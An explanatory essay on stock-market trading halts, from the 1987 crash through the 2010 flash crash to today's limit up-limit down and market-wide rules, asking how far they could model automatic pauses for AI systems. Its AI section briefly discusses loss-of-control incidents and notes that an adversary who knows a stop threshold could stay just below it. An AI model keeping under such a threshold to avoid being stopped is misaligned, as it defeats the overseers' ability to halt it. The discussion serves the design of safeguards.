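# The 2010 flash crash and trading halts as models for automatic pauses of AI systems

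## What an automatic trading halt is, and why one is proposed for AI

A trading halt is a temporary stop to buying and selling, either in one share or across a whole market. Officials can order a halt, and since 1988 US exchanges have also had a rule that automatically stops all share trading when prices fall a set amount below the previous day's close. Traders call such a rule a circuit breaker, after the switch in a household electrical panel. The best-known automatic halt came on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The turning point coincided with a five-second pause in one futures market. Some people who work on artificial intelligence and its regulation now propose similar automatic stops for AI systems. How far the comparison holds depends on how trading halts work.

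### How a modern market works

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock it trades, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. An offer to buy is a bid, an offer to sell is an ask, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. Suppose the book for a stock holds bids for 500 shares at $19.99, 800 at $19.98 and 300 at $19.95. A pension fund that sells 1,500 shares at whatever price it can get will use up the first two bids and sell its last 200 shares at $19.95. The price has dropped four cents, though nobody has learned anything new about the company. If there had been bids for 50,000 shares at $19.99, the same sale would not have moved the price. Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

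Many of the bids and asks near the current price come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the spread, the difference between the two prices. They don't want to own the shares for long. When prices keep falling, they end up holding the shares others are selling, so a market maker that is not obliged to stay will widen the spread or withdraw. Many market makers are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second or less, which means much of a modern order book can disappear before a person notices.

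People also trade the market as a whole. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies, and an index future is a contract whose value follows such an index, so its holder gains or loses roughly as if they owned all the shares in it. Futures need little money up front. For example, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up after the crash of October 1987, a professional hedging a position that month could take on $130,000 of exposure to the S&P 500 with a down payment of $7,500, while the same exposure in shares took about $35,000. The main contract of this type today is the E-mini S&P 500 future, which paused for five seconds in 2010. Investors can also buy shares in an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which holds a basket of shares, often all those in an index, and whose own shares trade on an exchange like any others.

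Arbitrage keeps these prices close together. If heavy selling pushes the future below the value of the underlying shares, an arbitrageur buys the future, sells the shares and keeps the difference, which brings the two prices back together. Similar trades keep an ETF near the value of its basket. These trades also spread selling from one market to the other within moments.

### The crash of October 1987 and the Brady report

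Between the close on 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31 per cent. It fell 22.6 per cent on the Monday alone, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of 1929. US shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 per cent of them changed hands.

The task force's report, usually called the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, traced the first falls to bad trade figures and a tax proposal, but concentrated on why they turned into a rout. One cause it identified was portfolio insurance, a strategy in which institutions sold index futures or shares by formula as prices fell, to cap their losses. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other traders anticipated these sales and sold ahead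 of them. Arbitrage spread the selling from futures to the New York Stock Exchange until, after midday, the exchange's automated order system became too clogged for arbitrageurs to use. Without their buying, futures fell to a discount to shares, which put further pressure on share prices.

The next day the trouble spread from prices to the trading system. Large order imbalances stopped trading in many shares, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordination. There were rumours that clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee payment, were in difficulty. Prices rallied that afternoon, and the task force credited the Federal Reserve's intervention with restoring confidence.

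The task force concluded that shares, futures and options were in economic terms one market, so halting trading in only one of them could make things worse elsewhere. It also concluded that liquidity had been partly an illusion, because each large seller had counted on a market deep enough for its own sales, but the market was not deep enough for all of them at once. It therefore recommended coordinated circuit breakers, fixed before any crisis. It accepted that halts could trap investors who wanted to leave and disrupt their hedging, but argued that halts would happen anyway. Jammed systems and improvised suspensions had stopped much of the trading in October, and the task force thought a planned stop was better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". This argument is strong when a market is about to break down, but much weaker when prices are merely falling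 fast.

### What halts are for

The simplest purpose of a trading halt is to give people time to think. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says that after the 1987 crash, regulators wanted pauses in which everybody could "take a deep breath" and gather information. A trader who sees a price drop cannot immediately tell whether the sellers have learned something or are only frightened.

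A halt also gives time to find buyers. Bids can disappear from the order book faster than bargain hunters learn that prices have dropped, so the Brady task force wanted exchanges to publicise order imbalances during the pause to attract buyers. *SEC administers a flash crash antidote* (Barr, 2010) recounts that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to a penny on 6 May 2010. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets, wanted simultaneous pauses for a similar reason, to give buyers and sellers time to trade at rational prices.

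A halt also gives firms time to test their systems, find and correct mistaken orders, and confirm their credit lines, and it gives clearinghouses time to establish who can pay. In October 1987, doubts about who could pay may have mattered more than panic, since market makers cut back partly because they feared a default.

The task force also hoped that the prospect of a halt would discourage strategies that depended on selling huge amounts in a short time, because investors would find it harder to believe that they could do so.

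### The rule of 1988 and its first use

In May 1988 a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator proposed stopping trading in shares, options and index futures for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls then equalled about 12 and 20 per cent. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, said that the rule was for rare events in which market processes seemed to be breaking down, and that he hoped never to see it used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Allow Trading Halts if Prices Plunge* reported that the SEC approved a one-year test on the eve of the first anniversary of the 1987 crash, over the objections of some in the industry.

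The working group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12 and 20 per cent, but the exchanges left them at 250 and 400 points for more than eight years while share prices rose. By July 1996 a 250-point fall was a drop of only 4.5 per cent, according to the staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). The exchanges halved the length of the halts in 1996, and early in 1997 they raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, levels the SEC still thought too low.

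On 14 October 1997, Susan Phillips, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, doubted in *Circuit Breakers* (Phillips, 1997) that anyone could call the rule a success. No market fall had yet triggered it, so nobody had any experience of restarting the market after such a halt. The rule first halted trading thirteen days later.

On 27 October, amid worries about financial turmoil in Asia, the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.54 per cent, by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a thirty-minute trading halt. Most traders waited, and few firms found the time useful. Trading restarted smoothly, and half of the S&P 500 shares on the New York exchange had traded again within two minutes, faster than on an ordinary morning. But prices then fell quickly. The Dow's loss reached 550 points at 3:30, and a second halt ended the day half an hour early. The next day the Dow dropped a little further and then closed up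 4.71 per cent.

The Working Group's staff concluded that the first halt on 27 October, which was also the first use of the market-wide rule, had been unnecessary. Falls of that size had happened on eleven earlier days since 1945, and there were no signs that day of failing systems, vanishing liquidity or insolvent firms.

Between the restart and the second halt at 3:30, S&P 500 shares fell by 0.10 per cent a minute, ten times the morning's pace. This fits the suspicion that traders hurry to sell before a halt they can see coming (the "magnet effect"). Yet the fall came in bursts and eased just before the threshold. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) also reports that several firms trading by quantitative model said the approaching halt had not changed their selling. The Working Group's staff declined to draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon, which seems right.

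In April 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, recalculated every quarter. Today the thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500.

### Automatic and discretionary halts

A rule agreed in advance triggered the 1997 halts automatically, so no official had to judge the situation as it happened. A household circuit breaker also works without anyone having to act. It opens the circuit when the current nears a level that could overheat the wires, and the larger the current, the sooner it trips, as *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024) explains.

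A discretionary halt happens only if a person sees the danger, judges it serious enough and decides to stop. An everyday example is the emergency switch in a factory, which Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, describes as "one big switch" that shuts off all the machines (Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). David Ruder, who chaired the SEC in 1987, faced that decision on the morning of 19 October. He had been considering a temporary halt, and with the Dow already down 200 points he told reporters that a halt would do little or nothing about the underlying causes of the fall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Yet to Issue Recommendation*. The Dow then lost another 300 points.

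The 1997 rule measured only the size of the fall, so it applied equally to an orderly decline and a breakdown. An official looking at the same market might well have left it open. But an official needs information, time to consult, and enough confidence to stop other people's business while it is still unclear whether anything is wrong. People can argue about an automatic rule in advance, when conditions are calmer, but whoever sets the threshold has to guess what the emergency will look like.

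### Why some people want automatic halts for AI

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. For the largest models, this uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished weights to compute an answer to a request. Both need compute, the chips and data centres that do the arithmetic, though training a model takes vastly more than answering a single request. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run one. A "pause" could therefore mean stopping a training run, which delays a future model but doesn't affect models already in use, or stopping a running model, which interrupts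 its current work and cuts off anyone relying on it.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as running code, using websites or placing orders, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking forum that expecting a human to approve every action of such agents "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Her remarks were about finance, where she worried that many agents might respond to the same prompt in the same way and amplify a market fall, much as portfolio insurers had in 1987. She said the Bank and its partners were considering market-wide guardrails similar to circuit breakers.

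The more general argument is that an AI agent can take many steps in the time a company needs to get its executives on a call, and governments need far longer to act together. If a dangerous process could run its course before the people responsible have finished conferring, they would have to decide in advance what stops it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency protocols for cases in which people lose control of an AI system. Automatic stops agreed in advance are a narrower idea. They also differ from most so-called AI kill switches. A bill now before Congress, for example, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but it leaves open who would use that ability and when.

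*Loss of control* covers accidents as well as cases where an AI system or a person works against those trying to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers only for accidents. It compares them to the automatic disconnection of power grids when the frequency of the current strays too far from normal, and part of the appeal is that such a stop is quick to reset. For adversarial cases, it recommends a planned series of escalating steps. One reason to treat these cases differently is that an adversary who knows the threshold for an automatic stop can try to stay just below it.

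## The crash of 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published two accounts of that afternoon. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* came out twelve days after the crash, and the fuller *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* followed on 30 September 2010. The second report traced the crash to one large sale of futures in an already nervous market, and economists, lawyers and the futures exchange have argued about that explanation ever since. All times in this section are New York time.

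### Before 2:32

Markets fell that morning because of the debt crisis in Greece. There had been street violence in Athens the day before, the price of insurance against a Greek default was rising, and investors were moving money into safer assets. The euro fell further against the dollar and the yen after 1:00 p.m., but the regulators' staffs considered the morning's losses "significant, but not extraordinary".

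Stop-loss orders and a slow trading mode at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) would both matter later. US shares had risen in twelve of the previous fourteen months, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades. Some investors had protected their gains with stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Between 2:00 and 2:30, the NYSE was also switching more and more often into its slow mode, which was designed to calm trading in any share whose price moved too sharply.

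### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 Waddell & Reed, a large mutual fund company, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset possible losses on shares it already held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the September account's finding that this was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

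Tying sales to volume keeps the seller a small part of a busy market, but it also speeds up selling in a panic, when volume rises. By CME Group's count, the E-mini traded about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30, 162,000 in the next five and 248,000 in the five after that. A program that kept to nine per cent of volume would have sold about 6,600 contracts in the first period and 22,300 in the last, more than three times as many, and into a much worse market. High volume is also a poor sign of liquidity. If two trading firms pass the same contract back and forth ten times, they add ten to the volume, but no one else has bought the contract.

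At first there were enough buyers. They included high-frequency traders and other firms that buy and sell within the day, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a heavily traded ETF that tracks the S&P 500, which passed part of the selling on to the share market.

The firms that routinely bought and sold within the day had little capacity to take on more contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They found that these firms' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while Waddell & Reed was selling more than twelve times that number.

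The decline accelerated at about 2:41, and the broad market lost another 5 to 6 per cent in four and a half minutes. At its lowest, the Dow was 1,010 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the threshold at the time was a 10 per cent fall. By 2:45:28, the E-mini's order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $55 million, which was under 1 per cent of the number of contracts bid for at the start of the day. By then the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts.

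### Five seconds

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a CME Group rule called Stop Logic. The market-wide rule is based on how far prices have already fallen, while Stop Logic is based on where they would go next. Whenever a trade is about to set off stop-loss orders, the system checks whether filling those orders would push the price out of a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. Suppose the last trade was at 1,056, close to the day's low, and that price sets off stop-loss orders to sell 2,000 contracts. Trading continues if there are enough bids at 1,050 or above to fill all 2,000, and stops if any would sell below 1,050.

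During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no order is filled. The system then runs the same auction that opens the market each day to find one restart price, and ordinary trading resumes. Pauses lasted 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract.

Trading in the E-mini resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and then rose, and SPY followed. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55, while the regulators' staffs described it as "nearly" there at 3:08.

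Waddell & Reed's program kept selling throughout, following the same rule during the crash before 2:45:28 and the rally afterwards. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts, more than half of the total, in about six minutes while prices were mostly rising, and finished at around 2:51. The market had already turned by then, so the end of the program's selling didn't cause the recovery.

### Shares that fell to a cent

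The trouble in shares continued after futures began to recover. Many stop-loss orders had turned into orders to sell at any price, and these reached the market just as buyers were withdrawing. Accenture fell to one cent more than two minutes after futures had turned.

Trades at a cent were possible because of stub quotes. A market maker required to post both a bid and an ask at all times could bid a penny and ask thousands of dollars, prices at which it never expected to trade. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* describes these quotes, which were banned later that year, as placeholders. Once every real bid had gone, the placeholder was the best bid left, and orders to sell at any price were filled at a penny. Buy orders were filled at placeholder asks in the same way, and Apple traded at one moment for almost $100,000 a share.

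Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less, made about 70 per cent of the sales at stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 per cent in the next five minutes. Orders from frightened small investors were a large part of the wider collapse in individual shares, but these investors were not the only people selling at absurd prices.

About 86 per cent of securities never fell as much as 10 per cent below their price at 2:40. Among those that fell 60 per cent or more, about 70 per cent were ETFs. Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price in line with the value of its holdings, but it requires reliable prices for those holdings and a way to sell them, and for some minutes both were in doubt.

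Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them. A seller whose shares had sold at 65 per cent below the earlier price got them back, but not one whose shares had sold at 55 per cent below. Cancellation also put buyers at risk, because a trader who bought at a very low price and resold as prices recovered could have the purchase cancelled while the sale stood. The staffs wanted cancellations to be more consistent and predictable, and CME Group, which cancelled no trades in share index futures that day, asked for standards fixed in advance.

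### Exchanges out of step

A US share can trade on many venues at the same time. On 6 May the venues had different rules for fast-moving prices, and trading could continue on one venue after it had slowed on another.

The NYSE's slow mode relied on "liquidity replenishment points". When a share's price moved too far too quickly, automatic trading in it on the NYSE paused so that more buyers or sellers could arrive. Other venues did not have to pause, so a broker with an order to sell at once could send it to one of them, perhaps one with hardly any bids.

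In May the regulators' staffs set out two opposing views of the NYSE's slow mode and did not choose between them. One was that it drained liquidity, because impatient orders went to thinner markets. The other was that it helped by gathering buyers on the NYSE, who then absorbed some of the selling. CME Group leaned towards the first view. Its paper of 10 May called the evidence inconclusive but suggested that the trouble came from mismatched rules among the share venues. The paper gave the following times for three shares that kept falling after the futures turned at 2:45:28.

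| Share | NYSE slow mode began | Lowest trade | Time of lowest trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |

Procter & Gamble and Accenture fit the theory that the NYSE's slow mode pushed prices down by sending orders elsewhere. Both reached their lows within two minutes of the NYSE slowing down. 3M does not fit, because its lowest trade came almost five minutes before the slow mode listed for it, so something else must have pushed it down. Mary Schapiro of the SEC told Congress that Procter & Gamble had dropped about 36 per cent and 3M about 18 per cent, which weakly supports the theory.

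A second mismatch involved NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange under the same ownership and the main listing venue for almost all ETFs. US exchanges normally have to pass an order on to another exchange that is showing a better price. If that exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, the rules protect customers by letting the others declare "self-help" and stop sending it orders. Two exchanges did this to NYSE Arca in the minutes before 2:40. Their customers could then no longer reach its bids through them, and the staffs suggested that this might partly explain why ETFs did so badly.

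### Rival explanations

The regulators' staffs found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, though in May they could not completely rule these out. In September they attributed the crash to a very large sale, carried out without regard to price, in an unsettled market short of buyers.

CME Group (2010) replied the next day that the sale was a legitimate hedge by the manager of a $75 billion portfolio and made up 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded on 6 May. It added that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest. CME Group had an obvious interest in defending a customer and its own market, but the last figure is hard to reconcile with the view that the program alone drove the final plunge. Waddell & Reed also defended the sale in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures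 in 'flash crash' probe*, pointing out that the market had rallied while the firm was still selling.

The share of volume that CME Group cites is the wrong measure, because many of the other sellers in those minutes were high-frequency traders who bought again moments later. Waddell & Reed was only selling, and by 2:45 the rest of the market had to hold 35,000 more contracts than before. The program could have exhausted demand from buyers by 2:41 and still been a minor seller in the collapse that followed. That is an inference, though, and the staffs also noted that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before, so size alone can't be the whole explanation.

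CME Group's claim in May that futures had gone on trading "in an orderly fashion" is harder to accept. It rested partly on a comparison showing that prices swung more in SPY than in the E-mini. The E-mini may well have been the more stable of the two, but with only 1 per cent of the morning's bids left, its market was hardly orderly.

Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. In an early draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six types and concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made the price swings worse. The later version has a narrower finding, based on comparing the traders' behaviour second by second on 6 May with the three days before, that their pattern did not change when prices fell. On all four days they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and when they were net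 buyers in one second, the price usually went up in the next. The slower market makers normally did the reverse, but their pattern changed in the crash.

This clears the high-frequency traders of having suddenly panicked, but it does not make them harmless, since a habit that does little damage on an ordinary day may do a lot when nobody else is buying. The study also relied on completed trades, so it could not show whether these firms withdrew bids before anyone accepted them. Nor is it an independent check on the regulators, because their September account drew partly on an early version of this research and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

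The economists Menkveld and Yueshen used Waddell & Reed's own trading records to study the link between the futures and SPY. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary of their work, arbitrage between the two may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If arbitrageurs stopped passing the selling on to shares, it would have stayed in the futures market and pushed the E-mini down further than the same sale normally could. Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately against waiting bids, and half were limit orders, which name the lowest price the seller will take. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that the program was less aggressive than this and never sent an order that would trade immediately against a waiting bid.

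Five years after the crash, US prosecutors and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders without intending them to be filled. They alleged that he had placed large E-mini sell orders far enough above the market price to avoid being filled, to make it look as if heavy selling was coming, and that this contributed materially to the crash.

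Aldrich and colleagues tested that part of the accusation using a record of every change to the E-mini order book, timed to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders well away from the market price had piled up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied. But across a range of sample days, they found that such build-ups had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash and unlikely that he could have foreseen it. In their simulation, a sale like Waddell & Reed's produced similar crashes when long-term investors had left and fast traders made up most of the market. This supports the staffs' account, although Aldrich and colleagues say other models could also fit the data.

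They admit that their test has a gap. If some trading programs were watching distant orders and withdrew because of them, nobody outside the firms could now prove or disprove it. The legality of Sarao's orders is a separate question from their effect on the market. The prosecutors' version would be more alarming, because it would mean that one fairly small trader could help bring down US share prices for a quarter of an hour.

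### Did the pause end the crash?

CME Group's October statement credited the pause with bringing in buyers and "ultimately leading to the market rally". SEC and CFTC staff were more careful in print, but their slides for a joint meeting that May included the line "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality" (SEC and CFTC, 2010).

The E-mini fell nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes, reached its low for the day in the second the pause began, and rose soon after trading restarted, even though the largest known seller was still selling. The pause plausibly helped by making it much safer to be among the first buyers. A trader who bids in a collapsing market risks buying just before the price drops again, but during the pause nobody could trade against a new bid, and the auction then matched all the waiting orders at a single price. The five seconds were long enough for trading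 programs to send new orders but too short for investors to find out whether there was bad news, so the pause can hardly have worked by giving people time to think.

But the rule itself partly explains why the pause coincided with the market's turn. Stop Logic pauses trading only when bids are so scarce that the next few orders would make the price fall sharply. A price that has fallen because buyers briefly disappeared is likely to recover when they return, with or without a pause. If the market turns at the pause, the last price before it also becomes the day's low. Had the market kept falling, the exchange would have recorded more pauses, and none would have become a well-known example.

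Aldrich and colleagues found that SPY trades began reaching the public price feed later and later at about the time the crash started, so traders were seeing out-of-date prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required late trades to be labelled as delayed. This happened shortly after the pause, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have held back because they couldn't trust the prices, and returned when they could tell which ones were old. Or the delays may simply have been a symptom of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call the labelling explanation preliminary, and allow that the labelling may have needed the pause to catch up, in which case the pause would have helped but not been enough by itself.

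SPY began to recover at about the same time as the E-mini without a pause of its own, but this is weak evidence about whether the E-mini pause ended the crash. SPY normally follows the E-mini within moments, so it would have turned then whether the pause rescued the futures or buyers returned to both for some other reason. Accenture and Procter & Gamble kept falling after the futures had recovered, so if the pause did end the crash, it did not do so everywhere at once.

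The same pause had stopped E-mini trading several times in the previous few years, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, in conditions the staffs thought similar. A fair test of the pause would compare price moves after each of those stops with price moves when bids were almost scarce enough to trigger it.

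## How single-stock and market-wide halts work in the United States

The United States now has two automatic trading halts that apply to every stock-trading venue at once, whereas on 6 May 2010 each venue had its own way of slowing trading in a falling stock. Limit up-limit down (LULD) covers single stocks and responds to fast price moves in either direction. The market-wide circuit breaker covers all stocks and responds only to how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous close.

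### The single-stock breaker of June 2010

Five weeks after the crash, the SEC announced its first fix, a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes on every venue if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Barr reported that the rule would start with shares in the S&P 500, in a trial running until 10 December. Nasdaq had just announced its own volatility rule, and Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading complained to Barr that the exchanges were still failing to coordinate.

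If a share trades at $100 at 11:00 and at $89.90 at 11:03, the breaker halts it until 11:08, but only after the $89.90 trade has happened. It does this even if that trade was a typing error. Moise (2023), in a presentation on how the rules developed, lists mistaken trades as one reason large shares halted too often. Trading also restarted badly after the halts.

The exchanges proposed a replacement on 5 April 2011, according to an SEC order published on GovInfo. The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, the exchanges began using it in 2013, and it became permanent in April 2019.

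### Limit up-limit down

The replacement tries to prevent the extreme trade from happening. Two data processors, which merge the quotes and trades of all venues into public feeds, calculate a range of permitted prices for each share. The summary published by the LULD Plan, the joint agreement that contains the rule, describes a procedure that runs as follows:

1. Average the prices of eligible trades in the share over the past five minutes. This is the reference price. The first one of the day is the opening price on the share's primary exchange, where the company has listed it, or the previous day's close if no trade took place in the opening auction.
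2. Multiply the reference price by a set percentage, then add the result to the reference price and subtract it. These two prices are the upper and lower bands, and trades must take place between them.
3. After 30 seconds, move to a newer average only if it is at least 1 per cent away from the current reference price.
4. If the lowest ask on any venue falls to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, start a "limit state" of up to 15 seconds.
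5. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the band within those 15 seconds, carry on. If not, the primary exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

As a formula, each band is the reference price ± (reference price × percentage). The percentage depends on the type of share and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, along with the more heavily traded exchange-traded products, a category that includes ETFs. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), published by the exchanges that run the plan, gives the current percentages:

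| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

Low-priced shares need wide bands because a few cents is a large percentage of their price. The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day for all Tier 1 shares and for Tier 2 shares below $3. Some funds use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily moves. Their percentage is multiplied by the same factor, according to the text of the rule on Justia (2024), a legal database. A Tier 2 fund that aims for three times its index's daily move therefore gets a band of 30 per cent.

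For example, if a large-company share closed at $100 yesterday and its trades over the past five minutes also average $100, its bands are $95 and $105. A fund sells to every bidder down to $95 and still has 40,000 shares to sell. Nobody may trade below $95, so it offers the rest at that price. The lowest ask in the country now equals the lower band, which starts the 15-second countdown. If buyers take all 40,000 shares, or the fund withdraws the offer, trading continues. If even 100 shares are still on offer at $95 when the time runs out, trading in the share stops on every venue for five minutes. The same share in Tier 2 would have bands of $90 and $110.

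The bands follow the price, so a slow fall never triggers a pause, however large it becomes. A share that lost half a per cent a minute for an hour would end about 26 per cent lower, but its five-minute average would never be more than 2 or 3 per cent above its latest price. A fall of 6 per cent in ten seconds would probably trigger a pause. The rule's designers did not intend it to protect against long declines.

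A security is in a "straddle state" when its highest bid is below the lower band while its lowest ask is inside the bands, so there is a seller but no buyer at a permitted price. This doesn't start the 15-second clock for an automatic pause, but the primary exchange may declare a pause if it thinks trading has become abnormal. Straddle states are common and can last for much of a day in some securities. The LULD Operating Committee considers them mostly harmless, a sign of wide spreads early in the morning.

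In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so roughly eight out of nine limit states ended without a pause. An average trading day had about 43 pauses. The first fifteen minutes make up less than 4 per cent of the trading day, but 17 per cent of the pauses happened then. About 65 per cent of the pauses were in ordinary Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or more, which make up 41 per cent of the securities covered.

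It is unclear whether the bands work better than the 2010 breaker. Economists at the SEC compared the two periods and found no reduction in clearly mistaken trades, which the bands were meant to block. They measured these trades by counting cancelled ones. They also found that pauses in Tier 2 shares were more frequent under the bands. In a 2026 filing to amend the LULD Plan, the exchanges nevertheless said they believed the plan had reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades.

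### The market-wide rule

The market-wide circuit breaker has three levels, all measured from the S&P 500's previous close. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's levels are:

| Level | Fall | Index value | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day, at any time |

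Unlike LULD bands, these values stay fixed all day. If the index falls to 4,650 at 10:00 a.m., all share trading stops until 10:15. If it then recovers to 4,800 and drops to 4,650 again at noon, trading continues, because each of the first two levels can halt trading only once a day. A further fall to 4,350 at 2:00 p.m. would bring a second 15-minute halt. If the index first fell to 4,650 at 3:30 p.m., trading would continue to the normal close at 4:00, but a fall to 4,000 would still end trading for the day immediately.

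### How a halt reaches every venue

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the chain of messages involved in a market-wide halt. The group consisted of the US stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

At 7:00 and again at 8:00 each morning, one of the two data processors works out the day's three levels and sends them to subscribers. From 9:30 it receives a new S&P 500 value every second from the company that calculates the index. When the value crosses a level, the processor sends out a breach message. Each primary exchange then sends a halt message for every security it lists, and the processors pass these on to all other venues. The process ends with a separate restart message for each security. Each exchange has agreed in its own rules to stop when the message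 arrives, so none has to decide whether the fall is serious.

Under the rules, an exchange does not resume trading in a stock listed elsewhere until it has received new LULD bands for it, which in practice means waiting for the primary exchange to reopen.

The LULD plan works in a similar way for single shares. The data processors supply the bands, and the trigger is the best price on any venue, so a stray quote on one exchange can't start a limit state while others show a better one. The exchanges and FINRA are all parties to the plan, which the SEC has approved. New exchanges also join, and in June 2026 the SEC published an amendment adding the Texas Stock Exchange, which expected to open the following month. FINRA applies the bands, with exceptions, to trades that brokers make away from exchanges. FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan* explains that a trade can take place outside the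 bands if it doesn't update the last sale price and is exempt from the rule that protects better quotes elsewhere.

Options exchanges' own rules require them to halt when the share market does. Futures halts are less closely coordinated with the share market. In 2020, CME Group, where the E-mini trades, did not subscribe to the share market's data feeds, so its staff learned of a halt by conference call.

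### 24 August 2015

The new rules had their first severe test on a Monday morning in August 2015, after share prices had fallen sharply in Asia. The E-mini reached its limit, 5 per cent below Friday's close, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the S&P 500 ETF, opened 5.2 per cent down and was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

In December 2015, SEC staff published an 88-page research note on trading during the morning of August 24. It recorded 1,278 pauses under limit up-limit down, 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The affected products paused more than three times each on average, while 80 per cent of exchange-traded products did not pause at all.

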